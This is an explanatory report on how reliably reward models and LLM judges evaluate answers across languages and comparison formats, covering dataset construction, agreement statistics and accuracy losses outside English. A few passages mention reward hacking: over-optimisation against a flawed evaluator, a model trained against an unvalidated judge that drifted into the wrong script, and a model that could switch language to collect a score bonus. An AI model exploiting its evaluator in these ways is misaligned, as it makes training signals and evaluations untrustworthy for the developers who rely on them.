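# Reliability of reward models and LLM judges across languages and comparison formats

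## What do reward models and LLM judges do, and what does reliability across languages mean?

Reward models and LLM judges rate the answers of language models. Developers train a reward model on preferences so that it can score answers, then use it to train other models or to select among their outputs. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, that evaluates answers with comments, grades or verdicts. Some judges need only a prompt, while others have had further training for the task. Developers use both reward models and LLM judges in place of human raters, who are slow, expensive and, in many languages, hard to find.

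Most of this work has been on English. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), who introduced *M-REWARDBENCH*, a test set for reward models in 23 languages, noted that developers train and evaluate these models primarily in English. For LLM judges, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-processing research and found 650 papers that mention them. Of these, 33 used LLM judges in multilingual settings or for low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text and annotated data.

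### What an evaluator is for

Suppose a user asks, "How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?" Answer A is "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." Answer B is "Twelve minutes in boiling water." Nearly everyone would choose A, because twelve minutes gives a hard yolk. The question, the chosen answer A and the rejected answer B form a preference pair. An evaluator should also choose A, without human input.

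Developers can use such verdicts to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model being trained writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the weights of the model being trained so that high-scoring answers become more likely. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The penalty guards against over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

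Developers can also use an evaluator without changing the model's weights. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to one prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, rejection sampling, in which the highest-scoring answers become training data for the next model. A filter instead blocks any answer that scores below a threshold. Anyone can also compare two chatbots by running both on a few hundred prompts, having a judge compare the answers, and counting the wins.

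A model trained against a weak evaluator can learn the evaluator's faults. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports training a model for the languages of India against a judge that had not been validated against human preferences in those languages. On tasks that called for output in English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indian-language source text instead. This single training run shows how much a model's behavior can change under a judge that has not been validated in the relevant languages, though it does not show that validation would have caught the problem.

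### Classifier, implicit and generative reward models

Gureja and colleagues sort reward models into classifier, implicit and generative models.

A classifier reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. It receives the prompt and one answer and returns a score, r. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the scores of two items into the probability that a person prefers the first:

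P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. If the model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5, the predicted chance that a person picks A is sigmoid(1.5), or about 82%. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over many preference pairs. This loss is large when the rejected answer scores higher than the chosen one, and it shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

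The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a general lemma that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt does not change any predicted preference. The egg question in Hindi is a different prompt from the egg question in English. If every training pair compares two answers in the same language, nothing in the loss ties the level of the Hindi scores to the level of the English scores. The two levels may still be close, since the same weights produce both.

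An implicit reward model is a by-product of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO does without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Anyone who has the trained model and the reference model from which it started can then recover a score:

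r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model assigns to the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, and β is a constant that sets how closely training keeps the trained model to the reference model. If training doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B, A outscores B by β log 4. The term Z(x) takes a lot of computation, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers share a prompt. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) therefore used only the ratio of probabilities to compare DPO models in *RewardBench*, the English test set on which M-RewardBench builds. Without Z(x), the resulting scores can rank two answers to the same prompt, but they can't show whether an answer in one language is better than an answer in another.

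A generative reward model is an LLM that writes its evaluation as text, and the term largely overlaps with "LLM judge". In the simplest case, a developer writes a prompt that contains instructions, the user's question and the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a well-known template from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. The template contains instructions to compare two answers, give a brief explanation and finish with A, B or C, where C means a tie. It also includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers, but the model may not follow it.

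Other developers train the LLM for the role. *GRAM* (2025) describes models that take a prompt and two answers and predict the label of the better answer. The generative models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) write a critique and then derive a score from it. The developers could not get this to work with an ordinary chat model, but they succeeded with one that reasons before it responds.

### One answer, two answers or a list

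In pointwise evaluation, the evaluator receives the egg question with answer A and returns a score, perhaps 5 out of 5. A separate call with answer B might return 2. In pairwise evaluation, it receives both answers together and returns "A", or a graded verdict such as "A is much better". Listwise evaluation needs at least three answers, so the example here adds answer C, "About six minutes." The evaluator receives all three and either ranks them (A, C, B) or names the best. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studies language bias in pairwise judges, uses the same three categories.

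Pointwise scores and pairwise verdicts can also be turned into a ranking. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, sort the scores, or combine the verdicts by voting or a tournament. Comparing every pair takes three calls for three answers and 45 for ten. The intended use also limits the choice of format. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with a reinforcement learning method that needs a score for every sampled answer, pointwise rating was the only one of their judge formats they could use.

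A standard classifier reward model gives consistent results across the three formats because it scores each answer separately. A pairwise verdict compares two of these scores, and a ranking sorts them all. If A scores 2.0, C scores 1.2 and B scores 0.5, then A beats C, C beats B, A beats B, and the ranking is A, C, B. Swapping the answers or adding a fourth doesn't change how these three compare. The same is true of an implicit reward model.

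An LLM judge that reads the candidates together has no such guarantee of consistency. It can score A 5 out of 5 and B 2 out of 5 in separate calls, then pick B in a direct comparison. It can also pick A over C, C over B and B over A, a cycle that no set of scores could produce. The question of whether format changes the verdict therefore applies to evaluators that read several answers at once.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which an evaluator ranks the chosen answer first, whether or not it compares the two answers directly. In RewardBench, the reward model rates each answer independently, and the one with the higher score wins. Malik and colleagues had LLM judges pick the best of four answers in one setting and rate each answer separately in another, then reported whichever setting worked better for each model. Two figures from the same leaderboard can therefore come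 from different formats.

### Four properties under one word

Calling a judge "reliable in Hindi" can mean that it agrees with Hindi speakers, gives the same verdicts as it does in English, scores answers on the same scale in both languages, or keeps its Hindi verdicts when the order of the answers changes. A judge can have one of these properties and lack another.

Accuracy is how often a reward model or judge agrees with human labels. Guessing gives 50% on preference pairs and 25% on most of RewardBench 2, where each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, so an accuracy score means little without knowing the number of answers. Lambert and colleagues report that disagreement among the annotators who supply the labels caps accuracy at 60 to 70% on some older preference collections.

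How much an evaluator's accuracy matters depends on how the evaluator is used. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that an evaluator that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, but can train a worse model through reinforcement learning than a less accurate evaluator would. Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and a correct ranking doesn't determine how far apart the scores are.

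Cross-lingual consistency is how often an evaluator gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages, whether or not that verdict is correct. To measure it, researchers need parallel data, meaning the same items in several languages. A judge that always picks the longer answer would often be wrong, even though its verdicts would be almost perfectly consistent across faithful translations.

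Accuracy does not guarantee consistency either. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs in English and on 80% of the same pairs in Hindi. Its verdicts in the two languages agree on every pair if it makes the same errors in both, but on only 60% if the errors have no overlap. Gureja and colleagues found that the most accurate models in their test were not always the most consistent.

Raw agreement can flatter a judge, because some of it would arise by chance. Researchers therefore often report kappa:

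kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a judge picks the first answer shown half the time in both English and Hindi. Chance agreement is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. If the judge instead picks the first answer 90% of the time in both languages, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 80% observed agreement gives a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

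Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, or between one judge's ratings in two languages, and Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on graded ratings, where the difference between a 4 and a 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than the difference between a 1 and a 5.

Comparability of scores means that the same content gets the same score in every language. When the scores differ, there is a score shift. Suppose a reward model gives a good answer 2.0 and a bad one 0.5 in English, but gives their Hindi translations 4.0 and 2.5. It ranks the good answer first in both languages, so it is accurate and consistent on this pair. But a filter with a threshold of 1.0 would block the bad answer in English and let it through in Hindi. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found shifts of this kind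 in real evaluators and point out that pairwise accuracy cannot detect them.

Whether a shift does harm in reinforcement learning depends on whether the model can choose the language of its answer. Rafailov and colleagues prove in a second lemma that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt does not change the best model that training could reach. So a bonus for Hindi does not change that best model if the prompt fixes the language of the answer. But if the model can answer an English question in Hindi, the bonus depends on the answer, and the model can earn more reward by switching language. Zhou and colleagues raise this as a possible consequence of the shifts they measured.

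Stability under reordering means that the verdict does not depend on the order in which the answers appear. A judge whose verdict does depend on order has a position bias. One can test for this by showing the judge both orders and seeing whether the same answer wins. A judge may pass this test in English but favour the first answer in Hindi. A benchmark can hide the bias completely if the answer labelled as better always comes first, because a judge that always picks the first answer then reaches 100% accuracy. Its accuracy falls to 50% when every pair appears in both orders.

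## How is multilingual preference data built and checked?

A team that wants preference pairs in Hindi or Indonesian can translate the prompts and answers from English and keep the labels, or it can create all three in the target language. Translation is cheap because a translation service can turn 3,000 English pairs into 3,000 Hindi pairs without anyone judging the answers again, but the original labels may not fit the translated answers. To create new pairs, the team collects prompts in the target language, has models answer them in that language, and pays native speakers to judge the answers. This costs far more per pair, and most projects compromise between the two approaches.

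### Translating English pairs

M-RewardBench is the main example of a translated set. Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the 2,985 English pairs of RewardBench into 23 languages. After people checked the translations, the team removed pairs with several translation errors in the prompt and pairs that made sense only in English, which left 2,869.

The removed pairs show how translation can make a preference label wrong. In one pair, the task is to give two rhymes for "moon". The chosen answer is "Soon, Loon", and the rejected answer includes "Clone", which doesn't rhyme. In Spanish, "moon" is "luna" and "soon" is "pronto", so a literal translation of the chosen answer would no longer rhyme but would still be labeled as preferred. In another removed pair, the task is to correct an English sentence with a stray comma. The team also dropped some programming tasks, such as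 questions about Excel functions, because machine translation handled them badly.

Filtering of this kind favours content that means the same everywhere. Of the 2,869 remaining pairs, 1,430 test reasoning, mostly in mathematics and code, where a correct answer stays correct in any language. The rest cover chat and safety, where keeping the English label means assuming that Hindi speakers would prefer the same answer as the people who chose it.

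Gureja and colleagues tested this assumption in three languages. They showed native speakers a sample of translated prompts, each with its two answers in random order, and asked which answer was better. They then counted how often the speakers' choices matched the original English labels, both before and after the filtering and refinement.

| Language | Agreement before refinement | Agreement after refinement |
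|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

The rise partly reflects discussions with the annotators, not just better translations. Most of the disagreements were in the safety pairs, where speakers had picked a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the gold labels to fit what the safety pairs are meant to test. The figures from before these discussions are a better guide to what native speakers pick unprompted. However, the same speakers did not judge the English originals, and some of them might have rejected the English label as well. The check also covers only 3 of the 23 languages.

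In a smaller exercise, team members who spoke Indonesian or Spanish labelled 50 random pairs and found some where the preference seems to have reversed. The paper prints three of the Indonesian examples. In one, the user asks for the best way to destroy an opponent at chess. One answer gives advice on strategy, and the other refuses to help with hurting people. The other two prompts are about the effects of taking many sleeping pills and a homemade tea for anxiety. Gureja and colleagues introduce the examples as conflicts between an Indonesian speaker and the English label, but in the caption they describe them as conflicts between the speaker and a reward model. All three pairs contrast a refusal with a helpful answer. English speakers also disagree about when a chatbot should refuse, so these cases are weak evidence that translation reversed the preference. They do show that a safety label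 reflects a policy that a native speaker may not share.

Poor translation can also lower an evaluator's accuracy while the label stays valid. To measure this, Gureja and colleagues built a second version of the benchmark with NLLB, an open translation model that earlier studies had rated below Google Translate. They ran ten reward models on both versions, and accuracy was 1 to 3 percentage points higher on the Google version. The evaluators, underlying items and labels were the same, so the difference must come from the translations. Some of the gap between English and another language on a translated benchmark may therefore be due to poor translation. The team did not test human translations, so it is unknown how much the Google translations also lower accuracy.

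### Prompts and judgements from native speakers

For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) wrote prompt templates in English with gaps for a country, a nationality or a holiday. In one template, the user is staying with a host family during a local holiday and asks which preparations a guest might help with and what they symbolise. Native speakers from each region translated the templates and filled the gaps. Large language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, then wrote two answers to each localised prompt.

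The dataset covers 47 language varieties, some of which belong to the same language. It separates Brazilian from European Portuguese and the Spanish of Mexico from that of Spain, and it includes Hindi in both Devanagari and Latin script. It contains 6,423 pairs, an average of about 137 per variety.

Annotators judged each pair of answers on one of four dimensions. Fluency covers grammar, clarity and coherence. Tone covers whether the answer is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair. Localised tone covers local expressions, politeness and cultural sensitivity, and localised factuality covers whether the facts are correct and complete for the locale. At least three annotators saw each pair in random order and rated both answers from 1 to 5, with ties allowed, using a rubric for the pair's dimension. Whitehouse and colleagues screened annotators with a test and trained one or two experts per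 language to give feedback and supply reference ratings. They collected 81,014 annotations.

Shared templates make the language varieties comparable because the questions are similar in each one, but they also mean that someone writing in English chose the subjects. Whitehouse and colleagues concede that prompts written independently in each language would better capture how its speakers structure a conversation. They spent their money on native speakers' judgements of the answers instead.

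Using prompts from real conversations avoids this problem. For the multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, researchers at NVIDIA took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had volunteered by April 2023. They generated new answers with 17 models whose licences allow commercial use. Three to five fluent speakers then compared two answers to each prompt and rated how much better one was than the other, from "slightly better" to "much better". The researchers told them to penalise answers in the wrong language.

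The 8,063 multilingual samples cover 13 languages, in proportions that follow the users who shared their chats. Chinese makes up 30.2% of the samples, and Korean, French and Spanish have about 10% each. Japanese, German, Russian, Portuguese and Italian each have between 5% and 7%. Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian each have between 2% and 2.5%, which is roughly 170 samples for Indonesian. Hindi and Arabic are absent. A developer who trains on this data therefore gets very little evidence about Indonesian preferences compared with Chinese ones.

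Labels in the multilingual part of the dataset cluster around a tie, while those in the general, science and coding parts cluster at "better" in one direction or the other. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that the multilingual annotators, supplied by a separate company called Translated, may have tended to hedge, or that the older ShareGPT prompts may have been easier, making the two answers closer in quality. The data cannot separate these explanations, because both the company and the source of the prompts differ from those of the general part. The difference therefore does not show that speakers of other languages have weaker preferences than English speakers. Exact ties also reduce the amount of usable data, because the researchers left them out of reward model training.

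Prompts from native speakers may have little to do with their culture. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) searched Aya, a large collection of questions and answers written by people in many languages, for material about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. They kept 1,324 of 4,909 Chinese items and 600 of 3,264 Japanese ones, but only 457 of 14,210 Arabic ones. The rest were general questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has.

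Questions about social norms and everyday common sense were especially scarce, perhaps because people rarely write down what everyone around them knows. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers studying abroad to search social media for phrases such as "culture shock" and write new questions inspired by the posts, which produced 646 questions. The full dataset, CARE, has 3,490 questions and about 31,700 answers, most of them generated by nine language models. Native speakers ranked the answers to each question by cultural appropriateness and rated them from 1 to 10. For training, the team paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one, which gives clear labels but leaves out the close calls where a judge would need the most help.

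A project that covers one language can write more of its prompts from scratch. In *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) did this for Indonesian, which has more than 200 million speakers. They object that prompts in translated sets such as M-RewardBench may sound unnatural or miss the local context. Fluent speakers prepared 522 prompts in ten categories, from creative writing to safety. Five language models answered each prompt, and two independent groups of native speakers rated every answer for relevance and fluency.

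An annotator who rates five answers to a prompt supplies the material for ten comparisons, which makes the method efficient. INDOPREF's 522 prompts could therefore give up to 5,220 pairs, and the dataset contains 4,099. Humans supplied the prompts and judgements, but language models wrote all the answers. Wiyono and colleagues also adapted some of the mathematics and coding prompts from educational material and online platforms, so their description of the dataset as fully human-authored needs some qualification.

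### Reusing votes, corrections and ratings

Some preference data is a by-product of people seeking answers to their own questions. On a public arena, a visitor types a prompt in any language, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Nobody sets language quotas, checks how well voters know the language or gives them a rubric. The language mix depends on who visits, so even a widely spoken language will have few votes if few of its speakers use the arena.

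Arena votes were a small part of the data in *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025), which gathered more than 3 million examples in 125 languages. Only the arena votes and *HelpSteer3-Preference* contained human preferences. The other sources covered general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Much of the language coverage therefore came from exam-style questions with known answers, which provide little evidence of what speakers of those languages like.

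To clean the data, Anugraha and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, evaluate every example three times, using different combinations of English and the example's own language. They kept an example only if the model reached the correct result all three times. For a mathematics question, this is a reasonable test of whether the translation kept the meaning. For a human vote, the "correct" result is the vote itself, so the filter discards votes the model disagrees with. Some of those votes will be careless, but others may come from speakers who noticed something the model missed.

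Professional translators' corrections of machine translations also provide ready-made preference pairs, because the corrected sentence is presumably better than the machine output. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) uses two collections of such corrections. The prompt is an English sentence with a request to translate it, the corrected version is the chosen answer, and the machine output is the rejected one. The paper uses 100 training pairs for each of eight languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

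A good pair of this kind isolates a specific mistake. In one German example, the machine left the English word "turncoat" untranslated, and the corrected version has "Verräter" ("traitor"). Other pairs contain no correction. Pokharel and colleagues print an English–German example in which the chosen and rejected sentences are identical, presumably because the translator found nothing to fix. A reward model gives identical answers the same score whatever its weights, so such a pair contributes nothing to training. A simple string comparison would filter out these pairs.

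Corrections to machine translations have a narrower scope than the other kinds of data. They teach a model to prefer fluent and faithful translations, which is useful, but they contain no evidence about whether an answer in Turkish is honest, well argued or suitably polite. If the machine translation was already good, the corrected version differs from it by only a word or two, and the difference may reflect the translator's taste.

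Translation ratings give more control over how hard the pairs are. For the part of M-RewardBench that tests translation, Gureja and colleagues used MAPLE, a dataset in which human translators scored five translations of each source text from 1 to 6. The easy pairs match the best translation with the worst. The hard pairs come from the middle three and have similar scores, but differ by at least half a point so that the labels would not reflect noise. There are 100 easy and 100 hard pairs for each of four directions (English to German, German to English, English to Chinese and Chinese to English), 800 in all. This part of the benchmark needs no translated labels, because humans scored the same translations that the evaluator compares.

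### What the agreement figures measure

Teams that collect new judgements usually report how far their annotators agreed. The results look alike at first sight.

| Dataset and source | Agreement | What lies behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| MENLO, Whitehouse and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha 0.84 | At least three screened annotators per pair, ratings from 1 to 5 |
| Multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Weighted Cohen's kappa 0.857 | The three closest verdicts per sample, after removal of samples with large disagreements |
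| CARE, Guo and colleagues | Alpha 0.84 (Chinese), 0.86 (Arabic), 0.92 (Japanese) | Extra annotators re-rated answers to 75 questions each, from 1 to 10 |
| INDOPREF, Wiyono and colleagues | Alpha 0.965 (relevance), 0.862 (fluency) | Two groups rated the same answers from 1 to 5 |

The kappa for *HelpSteer3-Preference* is high partly because the researchers filtered out disagreement. Each sample had up to five verdicts, and they kept the three that agreed most. They dropped the sample if even those three were far apart. This is a sensible way to get clean training data, but the kappa was calculated after the filtering, so it does not predict how often two fluent speakers would agree on a new pair of responses.

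Some multilingual preference data comes from only a few annotators. CARE used two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers for its main ratings, and one additional annotator for the Arabic check. Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators were few and came from a narrow demographic range. High agreement within such a group shows that its members applied the criteria in the same way, but not that a different group, for example an older one or one from another region, would have given the same ratings.

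MENLO has a much larger pool, and its history shows how much agreement depends on instructions. In an early trial, team members annotated prompts in five languages they spoke and struggled to agree on localised tone. Whitehouse and colleagues then rewrote the prompts and made the guidelines more concrete. Across the five languages, the share of tone ratings that differed by no more than one point between paired annotations rose from 75% to 84%. German and Hindi both rose from 74% to 92%, but Italian fell from 79% to 71%. Better guidelines reduce confusion, but they also replace part of each annotator's own idea of good tone with the rubric's.

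Across all 47 varieties and four dimensions, 80% of rating pairs were within one point of each other, which is hard to reconcile with an alpha of 0.84. If the other 20% differ by at least two points, the average squared difference is at least 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Given the reported standard deviation of 1.20, two ratings drawn at random would have an average squared difference of 2 × 1.20² = 2.88. An alpha based on squared differences could then be at most 1 − 0.8/2.88, or about 0.72. A different version of alpha or a different selection of ratings might explain the discrepancy. Even 0.72 would exceed the 0.54 that Whitehouse and colleagues list for PARIKSHA, an earlier dataset in ten languages, although the two projects asked different questions on different scales.

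Within MENLO, agreement varies little by language. Alpha, averaged over the four dimensions, ranges from 0.79 for Czech, Russian and European Spanish to 0.85 for Gujarati and Swahili. Agreement therefore need not be low for languages with less digital text, at least when a project can recruit, test and train enough native speakers.

### When annotators have good reasons to disagree

One MENLO template is a question about how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering. Suppose answer A is to ask directly, and answer B is to praise the dish and wait for the host to offer more. Readers in one country might find B evasive while readers in another find A rude, and both groups could be right about their own country even if they speak the same language.

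When translated data keeps its English labels, any group that disagrees with the English annotators is counted as wrong. Pooling annotators from two countries does not solve this problem. Suppose three annotators from the first country clearly or slightly prefer A (−2, −2 and −1), and two from the second clearly prefer B (+2 and +2). The procedure in *HelpSteer3-Preference* keeps only the three verdicts closest to one another. The final label is therefore −2, in favor of A, and the data shows near-perfect agreement, with no sign of the second country's preference.

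Something like this could happen in the Chinese samples. The researchers did not distinguish simplified from traditional Chinese when they selected prompts, and their multilingual annotators included people in mainland China (12.9% of the pool), Taiwan (6.0%) and Hong Kong (2.5%). The published figures don't show how often place of residence affected a verdict. It shouldn't matter for arithmetic questions, but it might for questions about forms of address or holidays.

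The most direct remedy is to define the population before collecting labels. For MENLO, Whitehouse and colleagues recruited annotators from the region where each variety is spoken, so that each label reflects a place as well as a language and Brazilian readers can't outvote Portuguese ones. Populations can't be subdivided indefinitely, however. MENLO has one set for Modern Standard Arabic, which is read in more than twenty countries, and the team still combined several ratings into a single score within each variety. They note that researchers could instead use the separate ratings to train models on a range of views.

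Guo and colleagues addressed the problem by labeling each question in CARE according to whether it applied to part of a country, a whole country, a continent or the world, and whether it concerned the annotators' own culture, a foreign one or none in particular. Developers can use these labels to separate regional customs from facts that hold everywhere, but the labels do not supply the missing opinions. A question labeled as specific to one part of the Arab world may still have been rated by an annotator who grew up elsewhere.

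## How much accuracy is lost outside English?

In 2024, Gureja and colleagues compared the accuracy of reward models on the English pairs of RewardBench with their average accuracy on the translated pairs of M-RewardBench. Every model did worse on the translated pairs. Generative reward models lost about 3 percentage points on average and 6 at worst, while classifier and implicit reward models lost more than 8 on average and more than 13 at worst. Scores on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.92, so English scores were a fair guide to which models would do better in other languages, but they overstated how accurate those models would be.

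### The 2024 baseline

Averages over 23 languages conceal large differences between evaluators in how evenly they perform. Five of the models that Gureja and colleagues tested show the range:

| Evaluator | Type | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative | 83.5% | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Generative | 76.6% | 74.3% (Korean) | 77.8% (Dutch, Portuguese) |
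| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | 76.2% | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Implicit | 68.1% | 57.5% (Persian) | 73.6% (German) |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | Classifier | 66.9% | 56.3% (Hindi) | 75.2% (Portuguese) |

Gemma 2 9B and URM Llama 3.1 8B are similar in size and have almost the same average, but URM is 2 points ahead in Spanish and 11 points behind in Hebrew. Tülu 2.5 13B RM is a usable evaluator in Portuguese but barely better than guessing in Hindi.

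The generative models had help from their prompt, which named the language of the question and the language required for the answers, and included an instruction to check that the answers used it. A classifier reward model gets only the conversation. Some of the generative models were also much larger than any of the classifiers, although the comparison between Gemma and URM suggests that size does not fully explain the difference.

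The losses also depend on the task. Gureja and colleagues give average losses for the ten most accurate models, seven of which are generative. Splitting their figures by type changes the picture, especially for ordinary chat:

| Category | Published average loss | Seven generative models | Three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 6.22 | 1.7 | 17.1 |
| Chat-Hard | 5.60 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 5.96 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
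| Reasoning | 2.26 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

(The running text of the paper gives 5.96 as the loss for Chat-Hard, but that is the figure for safety. The published averages also differ slightly from the means of the ten models' losses.)

In ordinary chat, no generative model lost more than 3 points, while URM and Tülu 2 13B DPO each lost more than 20. The generative models did not have this advantage on the harder chat pairs, where Llama 3.1 70B lost 11.6 points. Accuracy fell least on reasoning pairs, which make up half of the benchmark, so a model's overall score can stay high even if its accuracy on chat falls sharply.

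Gureja and colleagues found that evaluators tend to do better in languages with more data and in those written in Latin or Cyrillic script. They report the highest average accuracy for Portuguese (68.7%) and the lowest for Arabic (62.8%), but their full results don't quite match this. Averaging the scores of all 23 evaluators listed there gives 70.5% for Portuguese and 66.1% for Arabic, and the lowest four languages are Persian (64.1%), Hebrew (64.4%), Hindi (64.7%) and Greek (65.0%).

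These averages suggest that script matters at least as much as resource level. The paper ranks languages by how much data they have, with class 5 having the most. Hindi and Persian are in class 4 but score about 4 points lower than Indonesian (68.6%) and Ukrainian (68.4%), which are in class 3. None of the four lowest-scoring languages uses the Latin or Cyrillic script. Turkish is an exception, scoring only 65.6% despite using the Latin script and being in class 4.

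The separate translation test, in which the evaluator picks the better of two translations between English and German or Chinese, produced a different ranking. GPT-4o scored highest at 82.5%, with averages of about 93% on the easy pairs and 72% on the hard ones. Eurus RM 7B, a classifier, came fourth with 80.0%, although it scored only 67.3% on the general pairs. A model can therefore recognise faulty translations well and still judge answers in other languages poorly.

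Most models did better on the easy pairs when the translation was from English into another language. GPT-4o chose correctly in 98% of the easy pairs from English into Chinese and 91% of those from Chinese into English. On the hard German pairs, however, it did better on translations into English (71%) than on translations into German (61%). Each figure comes from 100 pairs, so the standard error on the hard pairs is almost 5 points, and smaller differences between directions may be noise.

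### Newer evaluators on the same pairs

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested a reward model and two LLM judges on M-RewardBench. They used the reward model to build preference pairs for training small multilingual models, and the judges to evaluate the trained models. The best evaluator, the judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, averaged 90.8% over the 23 languages, 7 points above GPT-4 Turbo. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 88.2%, 12 points above URM, a model of about the same size. Skywork's developers trained the reward model only on English preferences, but started from a multilingual language model.

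Magistral-Small-2509, a judge from 2025, scored 78.9%, lower than the older GPT-4 Turbo scored in 2024. Zhang and colleagues had Magistral and Qwen3.6 compare a small model before and after further training. Qwen3.6 favoured the trained version in all seven languages, but Magistral favoured the original in English and Danish. The result therefore depended on the choice of judge, and there were no human ratings to show which judge was right.

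Zhang and colleagues list the overall average and separate scores for German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese. Readers can use these to estimate the average for the remaining languages, which include Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Korean and Turkish.

| Evaluator | Six Western European languages | Remaining languages |
|---|---|---|
| URM Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 78.6% | 75.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 87.3% |
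| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 91.2% | 90.6% |

The newer reward model is far more accurate than URM in both groups, but the gap between the groups is still more than 3 points. For the LLM judges, the gap shrank from 1.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo to 0.6 with Qwen3.6. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and an average over the remaining languages could hide very low accuracy in one of them, as URM's average does with Hebrew.

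Zhang and colleagues give no English scores, so their results don't show how much of the gap to English remains. Some of the improvement could also come from exposure to the test during training, because RewardBench has been public since 2024 and a model trained on its English pairs may score higher on their translations.

### What translated pairs leave out

A translated benchmark contains only problems that exist in English. *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) also includes problems specific to other languages. Its five core subsets have 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, though no subset covers all 18. The table shows results for the two evaluators with the highest overall scores, GPT-4 and an earlier Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

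| Subset | Languages | Pairs | Chosen and rejected answers | GPT-4 | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11 | 1,970 | Correct and incorrect solutions to a mathematics problem | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Chat | 7 | 444 | Replies that people ranked higher and lower | 72.4% | 63.5% |
| Linguistics | 6 | 450 | Right and wrong answers about rhymes, homophones or alphabetical order | 91.7% | 77.5% |
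| Language hallucination | 7 | 1,203 | A clean answer and the same answer with foreign words inserted | 82.6% | 83.7% |
| Safety | 10 | 914 | A refusal and a harmful answer | 42.6% | 81.7% |
| Mean of the subsets | 18 | 4,981 | | 74.6% | 76.2% |

The linguistics subset includes rhyme questions, a type that M-RewardBench had to drop. Son and colleagues built them from elementary words that annotators compiled for each language. For language hallucination, they had GPT-4o write answers and then corrupt them with words from other languages, and they checked the results by hand. GPT-4o picked the clean answer in only 69.2% of these pairs. An open judge, Self-Taught-Evaluator-Llama3.1-70B, reached 97.6% on the same pairs but only 60.4% in linguistics, so success on one kind of language problem is weak evidence of success on another.

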